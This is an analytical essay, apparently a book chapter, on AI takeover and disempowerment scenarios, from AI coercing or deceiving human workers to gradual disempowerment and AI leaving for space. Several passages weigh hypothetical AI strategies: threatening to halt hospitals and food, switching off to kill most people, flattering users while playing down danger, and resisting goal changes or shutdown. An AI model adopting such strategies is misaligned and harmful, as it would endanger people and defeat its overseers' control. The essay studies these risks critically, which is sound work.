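Gregory Stock, a biophysicist who rejects the doomsday scenarios, makes fun of the enslavement story in an extract from his book. In Stock (2026), *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an AI considers making people its minions. It would have them build power stations, data centres and chip factories, and dig up rare earth minerals, a job "too messy for robots". They would also carry phones everywhere and hand over control of their weapons. Stock points out that people are already doing most of this, many of them working late.

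The joke fairly describes how much AI depends on people, but it doesn't show that people are its servants. The people who build data centres do it for wages, profits or national advantage, and they could stop. They would be closer to servitude if they could no longer stop.

Robots are still a small workforce compared with the world's more than three billion human workers. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in the world's factories in 2024, and companies installed some 542,000 that year. Most industrial robots repeat a few movements, such as welding the same seam, and people install, program and repair them.

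Robot production could grow quickly. The commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* imagines factories making 100 million humanoid robots a year, slightly more than the 90 million cars the world makes now. That is about 185 times the number of industrial robots installed in 2024. Even at that rate, building one robot for each human worker would take more than thirty years. It would take seven or eight years if each robot ran day and night and did the work of four people.

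Numbers alone would not make the machines self-sufficient. The weak links that limit economic growth would also limit their independence, because robots that did 99% of the work of making chips would still depend on whoever did the last 1%. In 2026, people still maintained every stage of the chain that Richards and colleagues describe, from mines to data centres. Full abundance, human extinction and departure into space all require machines that can run this chain alone, whereas enslaving humans is most useful to a machine before it can do so.

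People might be in a strong position until then. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, includes a simple model in which wages rise at first, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and collapse before automation is complete. An AI that needed electricians while wages were rising would find it hard to force them to work, because a guard can see whether a miner has dug a ton of ore but can less easily see whether an electrician has left a flaw in a transformer.

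Hiring or deceiving workers would avoid much of this trouble. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, expect AGI to act in the physical world through people or remote-controlled robots until it has capable robots of its own. Stock's imaginary AI persuades people that its projects were their idea, so it needs no guards and the workers pay for their own food. An AI with money could get much of the same work done by advertising jobs. Outright slavery is therefore a poor strategy for most of the time that machines would need human labour.

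Humans might also come to depend on machines. In Stock's most extreme scenario, a superintelligence waits a century while people come to rely on it for food, heat, transport and knowledge. It then switches itself off, 95% of humanity dies within months, and the machines later restart in a nearly undamaged world. They would have to repair whatever had burst, rusted or flooded, so the plan works only if they are already self-sufficient. But a threat to switch off could be effective much earlier. An AI that controlled hospitals and food deliveries might get its way by stopping them for a week.

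### Rule by the people who control AI

Machines could also help some people rule the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a dilemma for developers. A misaligned AGI that is able to dominate humanity may do so, but an aligned one does what its operators want, and they may use it to dominate everyone else.

A group with a monopoly on such a system could seize power openly or in secret, or manipulate people into accepting it as their government. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone can be trusted with so much power, and mention Carlsmith's suggestion that many people would take control of humanity if they could do it safely. Giving more people access might not help, since any of them could try to subjugate the others.

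Rule by a human could be harsher than rule by an indifferent machine. A machine has no obvious use for human servants once robots work better, but a human ruler might enjoy being obeyed and keep people enslaved even after their labor had no economic value.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume that AGI is powerful enough to dominate humanity, and argue from that assumption. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse worse, but that other techniques could in principle avoid this. They recommend making systems harder to misuse, restricting what they can do and, above all, good governance.

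The outcome then depends on how far ahead the leading group gets. If a dozen governments and companies have systems of similar strength, one that tries to conquer the others may fail, just as states with similar armies often deter each other. This might lead to a dangerous standoff, but no single group would control the world.

### How people could lose power without a takeover

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, nobody has to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting and shopping, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence may matter even more. Companies need workers, whose wages also make them customers. Governments need soldiers, officials and the tax revenue that Drago and Laine stress. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever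 been without it.

Both kinds of influence weaken if AI does the work better. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to faster rivals, and a state that does so fears falling behind its neighbours. Young people stop training for jobs that machines may soon take, which makes the machines harder to do without. Even if no AI sought power and every system did what its owner asked, the economy as a whole could serve people less and less.

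In the milder version, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers stop producing food because other things are more profitable. People end up like cattle on an industrial farm, depending on systems they neither understand nor influence.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could preserve such a belief without people. A mild early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their accounts became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would adopt the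 same personality after a few lines of prompting.

The state's automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders or threaten a coup, and might stop protests before they began. Elections could continue, but AI systems would draft and interpret laws that neither voters nor politicians could understand.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can harm one another as well as correct one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Correcting a problem in one can also move it to another. A basic income funded by taxes on AI companies would protect people from the economy but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

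Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. But limits on AI cost money, which gives companies and countries a reason to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop humans from gradually losing influence to AI.

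### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, the researcher who estimated the chance of explosive growth, accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI invest their money. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. Owners would also decide what culture AI produced, because they would pay for it.

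Davidson argues that truthful AI systems would warn the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies if they were about to lose control. There are perhaps a few dozen of these leaders, few enough that they could probably agree to prevent it. He therefore expects a small elite to end up in charge unless the AI is misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

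Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership and office don't guarantee control. English landowners were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began, but their wealth and power declined relative to those of entrepreneurs. The British government acts in the King's name, but he decides very little. The second example is less helpful than it looks, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, and it would be an ordinary takeover if AI replaced human rulers in the same way.

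The dispute is partly about whom the AI is aligned with. A ministry's AI might serve the ministry as an institution, in which case the minister could come to sign whatever it recommended. An AI that served the minister personally would avoid this, but an AI that personally served a country's leader could make that leader a dictator. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve this sort of problem. Corrigibility would make mistakes easier to reverse, but a company's AI would presumably take its corrections from the company.

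Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want. He thinks that if the problem is gradual, people will have time to respond, with AI's help. But they would have to notice the problem while they still had the power to act, and Davidson describes how they might not. In his most convincing version of the scenario, around 20 leading AI companies compete to sell systems that flatter their users and play down the danger. People who object deploy less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks.

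In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that in this story every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, fight back and change course. They may do so before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He calls an upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity".

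He is probably right that such a large change would not happen quietly. But conflict wouldn't necessarily leave people with more power, since frightened governments might automate their armies faster. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, although they say little about how it would unfold. They expect those who resist to lose out to competitors who don't.

Their claim that a state treats its people better when it needs them has historical support. Mass education, for example, spread when states needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They also assume that AI will become the better choice in almost every role. The least developed part of their argument is the step from most people losing their influence to even the owners and rulers losing theirs.

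### Humans kept in comfort

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one catastrophe in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have no real say in the direction of civilisation. The paper represents human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, as a conceptual shorthand, and counts its loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain it. By this definition, people who let AI run everything but could take back control next year have not permanently lost their influence.

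*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get things worth having. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The owner of a pampered cat dominates it and decides its future, but the cat may still get almost everything it wants.

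Comparing humans to pets is more comforting than comparing them to cattle, but owners still decide which pets may breed, and over generations they have changed dogs and cats to suit themselves. A machine that preferred calm people, or a population of only a few thousand, could control human breeding in the same way while treating each person kindly.

A superintelligence would need little energy to keep humanity alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by MIRI's figures humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the machine would keep people only if its goals included having them around or if it had some use for them.

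### The case for mutual benefit

Some optimists point to examples of such uses in nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could wipe out bees but protect them, because bees pollinate crops. In the same way, it might take an AI fewer resources to send people to look for a rare orchid than to build robots to do it. It might also learn from people about taste or emotion, or keep them in case they became useful later.

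On this view, greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make conflict more likely. An AI clever enough to destroy people would also be better at avoiding them and at finding ways to cooperate. People don't employ ants to inspect narrow pipes, partly because nobody can explain the job to an ant, but people and AI can talk to each other. Fighting is also risky, since even weak opponents can do a lot of damage when they are desperate.

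Peaceful relationships between species are very common, which is a good reason not to assume that conflict between humans and machines is inevitable. But they are a weaker guide to a relationship with something that can build its own workers, because greater intelligence also makes people easier to replace. Farmers protect bees because pollination is hard to do any other way, whereas a superintelligence with good robots would have many other ways to pollinate plants. These relationships also don't show that humans would be safe with a machine that was indifferent to them. Because people wanted the land, they wiped out many rainforest species they had nothing against.

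Some optimists also count the domestication of humans as a good outcome, since a house cat no longer has to hunt for food. They believe people and machines could both benefit even if people had no power at all.

### Moral reasons to treat people well

A superintelligence might also treat people well because it thought it should. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, and rates his confidence in each. (A sentient being is one that can have experiences, such as pain.)

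| Principle | What it would involve | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | Treating people as it hopes its own successor will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | Having more compassion and fairness than less sentient beings | Low |
| Finer moral distinctions | Judging individuals separately from humanity as a whole | High |
| Greater moral variety | Some superintelligences being much kinder than any human, and others much crueller | High |
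| Insurance | Preserving species in case they have qualities it can't replace | High |
| Precaution | Protecting beings that might be able to suffer | High |
| Family preference | Favouring people because they created it | Low |
| Gradualism | Putting its own needs above those of less sentient beings | High |

Van Belle concedes that he has no empirical evidence for these principles and that the ratings are subjective. He also assumes that a sentient superintelligence would hold moral beliefs and act on them. This assumption matters most because, under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could lack such beliefs. To his credit, he doesn't assume that greater intelligence brings better morals.

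Recurprocity, his most original idea, applies the golden rule to a chain of ever more capable minds, with each treating its predecessor as it wants its successor to treat it. This would be persuasive to a machine that couldn't control its successor, but one that designed its successor could give it friendly goals, and so would gain little protection from being kind to humans first.

The insurance principle depends on whether people have something machines can't copy. Van Belle suggests the experience of living in a body, such as enjoying a meal or having one's heart broken. If machines can't copy that, they would have a reason to keep some people, but perhaps not all eight billion, and not necessarily to let them run their own lives.

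He also advises people to improve the machine's opinion of them by training AI on less hateful material, using clean energy to build it, and treating each other and animals better. His sample scorecard gives humanity high marks for investing in AI and poor marks for the purposes it gives AI systems. Most of these changes would be worth making anyway, but they would influence a superintelligence only if it judged people by something like human standards.

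Van Belle is highly confident in both precaution and gradualism, and humans already apply the two together. For example, people in Britain still eat lobsters, although the country's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 recognises them as sentient.

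## Why an AI might leave for space

A machine that had no use for people and nothing against them might still go away, because nearly all the energy in the solar system is somewhere other than Earth. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. In one second it releases as much energy as humanity, at its present rate of roughly 20 trillion watts, uses in 600,000 years. Sunlight spreads out over a whole sphere, and Earth catches only a disc as wide as itself, so its share is

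$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{R^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

where *R* is Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun. These 4.5 parts in ten billion still come to nearly 9,000 times what people use, so a machine with modest needs would have no reason to look further.

A machine economy that kept growing would have a reason to leave Earth. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) recounts a 1964 calculation by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who found that if human energy use grew by 1% a year, it would equal the Sun's output in 3,200 years. The table repeats his calculation from today's energy use and adds two faster rates.

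| Growth in energy use per year | Years until it equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | Years until it equals the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 910 | 3,070 |
| 2% | 460 | 1,540 |
| 30% | 35 | 117 |

If an economy grew 30% a year, the usual benchmark for explosive growth, and its energy use grew at the same rate, it would need more energy than Earth receives from the Sun in 35 years. Fusion power would not help for long, because releasing as much heat as the Sun delivers would make the planet lethally hot. Whoever ran the economy would have to slow its growth or move industry into space, so the first machines to leave Earth might be sent by their owners.

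Haqq-Misra and colleagues object that Kardashev assumed endless growth in energy use without asking what anyone would need the energy for. People do eventually have enough heating and hot water. The objection applies less to a machine with a goal it can never finish, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

Materials are a weaker reason to leave than energy. Earth contains about half of the rock and metal in the inner solar system, while Mercury has 5.5% of Earth's mass and the asteroid belt about 0.04%. But most of Earth's material is too deep to mine, and freeing one kilogram from Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, compared with 9 million on Mercury and about 130,000 on Ceres, the largest asteroid.

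Mercury could provide enough material for a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. A machine that took the planet apart would have nearly 8 kilograms of material for every square metre of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. The asteroids would supply only 57 grams per square metre, which is lighter than office paper. Sunlight at Mercury is also almost seven times as strong as at Earth.

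### What space is like for a machine

Robots need no air, food or gravity. Metal does not rust in a vacuum, and a satellite in the right orbit has no clouds and almost no night. According to Google, a solar panel in low Earth orbit can produce up to eight times as much power as one on the ground, a figure that appears in Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*

Radiation in space can also cause errors by flipping a bit in a chip's memory from 0 to 1. Before Google sent chips into orbit, its engineers exposed some to five years' worth of radiation in a particle accelerator, and Scripps News reports that a restart usually cleared the errors. This is encouraging for low orbits, which Earth's magnetic field partly protects. Machines between the planets would lack this protection and might have to last for decades.

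Heat is a bigger problem than it sounds, given how cold space is. A computer on Earth passes its heat to air or water, but in a vacuum it can only radiate heat away. A perfect radiator sheds

$$\frac{P}{A} = \sigma T^4$$

where *P* is power, *A* is the area of the radiating surface, *T* is its temperature above absolute zero and *σ* is a constant of nature. At room temperature this comes to about 460 watts per square metre, so a data centre using a gigawatt would need a panel of about one square kilometre that radiated from both sides.

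The fourth power in the formula also makes the cold less attractive for computing. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a computer running at a tenth of room temperature could in theory use a tenth of the energy. But each square metre of its radiator would shed only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so it would need a thousand times the radiator area to do the same amount of computation.

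An AI spread across space would face delays in communication between its parts. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, 10 to 35 minutes to reach the asteroid belt, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Even a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance would be over six light-minutes across. A processor running a billion steps a second would complete almost 400 billion steps before a message arrived from the far side. A machine this large could hardly act as one mind, and its distant parts might develop different goals. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right that a capable agent tries to preserve its goals, such an AI would have a reason to stay compact.

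Launch and repair add to the cost. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts current launch prices at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram. The energy needed to free a kilogram from Earth's gravity would cost only a few dollars if bought as electricity, so launch prices could fall a long way before reaching a physical limit. Repair costs are harder to reduce. On the ground, a technician can swap a failed part in minutes, but a machine in the asteroid belt would need robots and spare parts on site, and eventually a factory to make them.

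### Companies that move out

The earliest detailed forecast of AI leaving for space starts with ordinary business. It comes from Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist who expected robots to be better than people at every job by 2040. The journalist and novelist Charles Platt described Moravec's views in a 1995 *Wired* article, which is in Elon University's database of old predictions. Moravec returned to the subject in his 1999 book *Robot*.

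In Platt's account, robots go to space to serve their owners, not to rebel against them. To work as efficiently as possible, they look for cheap energy and raw materials, and for places with few rules. The asteroid belt has plenty of minerals and no residents to object to noise or pollution. A company sends a small "seed colony" of robots, which use local ore and sunlight to build whatever they need, including more robots. They drop finished goods to Earth, or do dangerous research and radio the results home in code.

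Then the company goes bankrupt, leaving the colony unsupervised. Moravec calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines compete, improve quickly, and turn all the material around them into more machines. He expects little warfare among them because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces".

The bankruptcy is the most original part of the forecast, because it lets machines escape human control without wanting to. It is also the easiest part to prevent. A bankrupt company's ships and mines go to its creditors, and an owner able to send a shutdown command could do so from Earth. Space is also regulated, and SpaceX had to ask the US communications regulator for permission to launch its planned data centres. Moravec's argument about warfare is weaker still, since human states have often gone to war with a third state watching, and a quick victory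 leaves little for the third state to take.

### Leaving out of indifference

In a blog essay on the singularity, Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian entrepreneur and self-described amateur philosopher, says people expect a war with machines because they overrate their own importance. He calls this anthropocentric bias. He argues that species mostly fight over resources or because they act against their own long-term interests, and that a superintelligence would have better things to do. He expects it to head for the Arctic, where the cold would help cool its computers, and then for the stars.

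World of Weird Things' *Would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015) calls the idea interesting but flawed. It argues that Svedic, like those who predict a robot uprising, treats the machine as a being with its own plans and forgets the people who design it. A machine built to run hospitals would not leave for the stars unless its goals led it there. Svedic's remark about bias also applies to his own story, because getting bored with inferior company and moving somewhere better is very human.

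In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, the economist Gans gives a version of the argument that depends only on the AI's self-interest. There is far more to gain off Earth than on it, so he asks why a superintelligence would fight over Earth. Like Barak, he thinks it would also preserve what it might need later, though he adds that it might still control people, perhaps without their noticing.

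Gans's point becomes very strong for a machine that wants as much sunlight as possible. If it leaves Earth alone, it gives up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Fighting for Earth's share is worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything in the attempt is below about one in two billion, a smaller risk than any general has ever faced.

But the calculation assumes that the machine can already reach the rest of the Sun's output. At first it has none of that output and needs Earth's factories and rockets to get any, so everything within its reach is on Earth. The calculation also matters less once the machine is so strong that attacking Earth carries practically no risk. Leaving and ignoring humanity makes most sense between these two stages, when the machine can already live in space but people can still hurt it. Even if wealth in space gives it a reason to go there, that doesn't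 give it a reason to give up anything on Earth.

### Leaving something behind

Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe a kinder departure in their scenario "Deus Ex Machina". Artificial minds become sentient, leave Earth, build huge structures across the solar system and explore beyond it. They leave people a few technologies, called "gifts", which provide plenty for everyone without harming the planet. By about the year 3000, machines cover the whole surface of Mars and Venus, and Earth's air is as clean as it was before farming.

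This is one of ten scenarios for the next thousand years that the researchers developed to help astronomers decide what signs of alien technology to look for. They began with eight features of a future society, such as whether goods are scarce, who holds power and where most machinery is. The options for these give 5,760 combinations. The researchers then ruled out pairs of options that seemed inconsistent, such as rule by one person in a society without hierarchy. Anthropic's model Claude wrote arguments for and against each pair, but it made mistakes, and people decided which pairs to rule out. Merging similar results left ten scenarios. Claude drafted a few hundred words on each, and the researchers checked and revised the drafts.

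The researchers say that none of their ten scenarios is more probable than another. Their method also required humans to survive in every scenario, so "Deus Ex Machina" can't be evidence that departing machines would spare anyone. The scenario has a Dyson swarm that captures a large part of the Sun's energy, yet its total energy use is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The researchers got that total by giving each of 200 trillion inhabitants the energy a person needs for a good life today, which is an odd measure for machines. The explorers also travel faster than light, which known physics does not allow.

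A machine that didn't care about people would have no reason to leave them the gifts, and one that did care would have a reason to stay and look after them. A caring machine might still go if it thought people should run their own lives. That would avoid what happens in "With Folded Hands", where the robots' care takes away everyone's freedom. A machine might also give the gifts in exchange for being allowed to go.

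People and machines might strike a bargain in which people keep Earth and machines take the rest of space. "Out of Eden" is the closest of the ten scenarios to this, but it separates two groups of people rather than people from machines. Opponents of technology restore Earth to a pristine state and limit their own growth, while supporters of technology spread through space with their machines. Both groups live in peace and have stable populations.

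A treaty between people and an AI would be harder to enforce once the AI had left for space. Before leaving, it would need launch sites, chips and power, so people would have something to bargain with. Afterwards they would have very little, and the AI could break its promise at any time, even a hundred years later. The treaty would be safest if the AI valued keeping its word, but if people could trust it that much, they would be safe from it even if it stayed on Earth.

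### Machines as heirs

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work helped make modern AI possible, sees departure as something to be proud of. In a 2017 speech to a United Nations summit, summarised in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he predicted human-level AI within a few decades and superhuman AI soon after. He said these systems would realise that most resources are outside "our thin film of biosphere", set their own goals and expand where people cannot follow.

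He expects them to start this century and to fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, travelling by radio at the speed of light. A mind made of software could in principle travel that way, but only to a place that already has a receiver and a computer to run it. The first machines to reach any star would have to travel there physically, so the pace of the expansion depends on the speed of spacecraft. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so his timetable requires ships that travel at a good fraction of the speed of light.

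Schmidhuber told his audience that humans would not remain "the crown of creation", but that they could find beauty in being part of a larger process. He compared the arrival of AI to the origin of life. In this version, the machines are humanity's heirs, much like the "Descendants" in Tegmark's list.

Parents are usually glad when their children surpass them, but they also expect the children to keep some of what they were taught. Whether machines would do so depends on alignment. Machines that filled the galaxy might count as humanity's legacy if they were curious about music and mathematics, but not if they kept only our technology and spent their time counting grains of sand. Schmidhuber's claim that the universe "wants" to become intelligent doesn't show which outcome is more likely, or whether anyone now alive would agree to let machines take over from humans.

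### Withdrawal into computation

Golem in Lem's story and the operating systems in *Her* leave without going to outer space. The futurist John Smart proposes a similar departure as a general law, which he calls the transcension hypothesis. He observes that technology keeps doing more with less space, time, energy and material, as computers have since they filled whole rooms. Civilisations that continue in this direction would build ever smaller and denser machines, end up in something like a black hole, and in effect leave the visible universe.

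Signal delay gives this some support. Light crosses a machine one metre wide in about three billionths of a second, so a mind that valued speed would do better in a small box than in a cloud around the Sun. But a dense computer has little surface through which to shed heat. It would also need energy, and a machine that wanted to keep thinking for billions of years might collect fuel over a wide area and do its thinking in the middle. Smart's trend toward smaller machines is real for electronics, but ships, power stations and solar farms have been getting bigger.

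### Why leaving starts on Earth

All these departures except the last require machines that can sustain themselves on what they find in space, and even a machine that withdrew into a box would have to keep the box running. A seed colony weighing 1,000 tonnes would cost $1.5 billion to $2.9 billion to launch at current prices, much less than a large data centre costs. If the colony could double in size every year and never ran short of power, it would turn all of Mercury into machinery in about 58 years.

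But nobody can build such a colony. To copy itself, it would have to make everything it contains, including advanced chips, which come from factories that depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. Even if it could make 99% of its weight, having to import the other 1% would limit its growth, just as weak links limit growth on Earth. Growing to a million tonnes would require 10,000 tonnes of imports, at a launch cost of $15 billion or more. Growing to a billion tonnes would cost at least $15 trillion.

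An AI that wanted to leave for good would first need a self-sufficient machine industry, or something close to one, and the obvious place to develop it is Earth, where the mines, factories and engineers already are. It would also need rockets, launch sites and years of testing. It could hardly do all this in secret, so either people would help, because they wanted the products or wanted the AI gone, or the AI would have to control them first. The departure story therefore can't begin until a good part of one of the other two has happened.

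### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to put AI hardware in space because AI needs a lot of electricity, and data centres on the ground face local opposition and strain water supplies. The table lists the main projects as of late November 2026.

| Company | Plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | Data centres in orbit | Launched one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small AI model with it |
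| Google | Clusters of 81 satellites linked by lasers | Launched a test satellite with four AI chips on 1 October 2026; plans to launch two more in 2027 |
| SpaceX | Up to 1 million satellites | Received US approval on 25 November 2026; plans its first deployment in 2027 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 satellites | Filed its proposal in March 2026 |

Google has published the most detail about its project, Suncatcher. The test satellite is the size of a refrigerator, and its solar panels supply about one kilowatt, roughly what a microwave oven uses. Its chips run for only 15 minutes at a time and then shut down to cool (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). The experiments will last about a year, but the satellite could stay up for six years before it falls back and burns. In November, Google booked a heavy-lift rocket from Blue Origin for later Suncatcher satellites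 (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

SpaceX's plan is far larger. Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026) reports the approval, but the satellites have not yet flown. In January 2026 Elon Musk said space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two or three years. Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit* reports that a SpaceX executive later promised computing in orbit in 2027, and that experts have doubts about launch capacity, cooling, radiation and debris.

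Google expects orbital computing to become practical only around 2035, and only if launch prices fall to about $200 a kilogram. At an optimistic 10 kilograms of panels, radiators and chips per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $15 billion to $29 billion today, or $2 billion at $200 a kilogram. The investment firm ARK estimates that SpaceX's own launch costs have fallen 95% since 2008, to about $1,000 a kilogram. They would need to fall another 80% to reach $200. Musk sells rockets, so Google's date is probably the better guide, although Google's parent company owns a large stake in SpaceX and would also gain from a boom.

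None of this is evidence that an AI wants to leave. People chose these projects, companies will own the satellites, and the chips will do the same work as chips in Virginia or Ireland. The satellites can't repair or copy themselves, and every replacement has to come from Earth. If the projects succeed, they will show that large numbers of AI chips can run in space at an affordable price, which removes one practical obstacle to departure. None of the projects addresses the much bigger obstacle, which is making those chips out of asteroid rock.

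### The missing machine civilisations

If intelligent machines tend to spread through space, machines from other civilisations might have done so already. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The economist Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that any advanced civilisation people met would probably be an AI. He cites a calculation that self-copying probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 500,000 years. Crossing its full width would take closer to a million years, but either time is short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years. Yet astronomers have found no sign of anyone, even though a Dyson swarm would give off waste heat that infrared telescopes might detect.

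The silence suggests that few civilisations arise, that few of them build machines that expand, or both. Machines might not spread because they destroy themselves, lose interest or, as Smart suggests, turn inward. But if humanity is the first technological species in the galaxy, we would find silence even if every civilisation that gets far enough sends out machines. Naudé considers it almost impossible that humans are alone, given the number of planets, and supposes for illustration that intelligent life arises on 1% of them, but nobody knows the true figure, which could be one in a trillion trillion.

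Machines could also be in space without our noticing them. Naudé discusses the "dark forest", an idea from a novel by Cixin Liu, in which civilisations hide because anyone who finds them may strike first. He supports it with a simple game in which an attacker gains safety and loses nothing, so the conclusion follows largely from the payoffs he chose. A civilisation could not easily hide while using most of a star's light, because it would give off waste heat that others could detect.

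Haqq-Misra and colleagues give a more mundane reason why such a civilisation might go undetected. In both "Deus Ex Machina" and "Out of Eden", Earth's atmosphere has returned to its state before farming. A distant astronomer analysing its light would see a living planet with no industry, and could easily miss the machines on neighbouring worlds. Smart's hypothesis has a further problem as an explanation. It must apply to every civilisation, because a single one that preferred to expand could have filled the galaxy by now.

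## Whether an AI that expands into space would spare the Earth

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that the solar system is too big for a superintelligence to bother with Earth. Yudkowsky answered them in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury-goods group LVMH, whose fortune he put at $170 billion.

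A Dyson swarm that left a gap for Earth's sunlight would give up about 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of its energy. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77. He could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he doesn't, because he has no reason to. The stranger can't get the money by selling him a cookie either, unless Arnault values the cookie at more than $77 and can't buy one for less elsewhere.

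Yudkowsky is not calling Arnault mean. Arnault would spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but his desire would explain the purchase, and his wealth would explain very little. Even if he gave away his money at random, $77 at a time, he could make only about 2.2 billion gifts before he ran out, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

This refutes the claim that Earth is safe because space is large. With the rest of the solar system available, a machine would give up little by sparing Earth, but that doesn't give it a motive to do so. Whether it would have one is a separate question, on which Arnault is a less gloomy example. In 2019 he and his company pledged €200 million, more than a thousandth of that fortune, to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral.

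The gap would matter even if the swarm kept the planet warm, because collectors between the Sun and Earth would absorb sunlight and give off infrared, which crops can't use to grow.

### Whether a machine could have enough

A machine that already had all the energy it wanted would lose nothing by leaving the gap open. On the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* and answer that it probably can't. Some wants can be satisfied. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land stockpiles oxygen. People are harder to satisfy with money or praise. Someone with both kinds of want is never satisfied overall, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with many goals would be like that.

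Some made-up numbers show how strong this argument can be. If a machine has 1,000 goals, and each has an independent 99% chance of being satiable, the chance that all of them are is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or one in 23,000. But the goals may not be independent. If developers found a training method that limited how much a system wanted of anything, it might limit all 1,000 goals at once.

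An AI with one modest goal might not be safe either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to paint one car red. It could always use more energy to make sure the car was red and to build defences against anyone who might paint it blue.

They also argue that an AI would not have to choose between Earth and space. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although few people wish them harm and many try to protect them. People want timber and farmland, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up land they already have. An AI could likewise mine both the asteroids and Earth.

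The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful, arguing in an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself content and would then have no use for endless water, energy or land. He suggests deliberately giving fairly smart AI this ability so that it could turn itself into "a harmless stoner". He adds that as rich societies grow, they already consume more services and strain natural resources less.

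An AI would judge the rewrite of its goals by the goals it has now, so it would usually have a reason to refuse, as Bostrom argued. A machine that wanted the feeling of success for its own sake might accept, but it could still want to protect that feeling from anyone who might switch it off.

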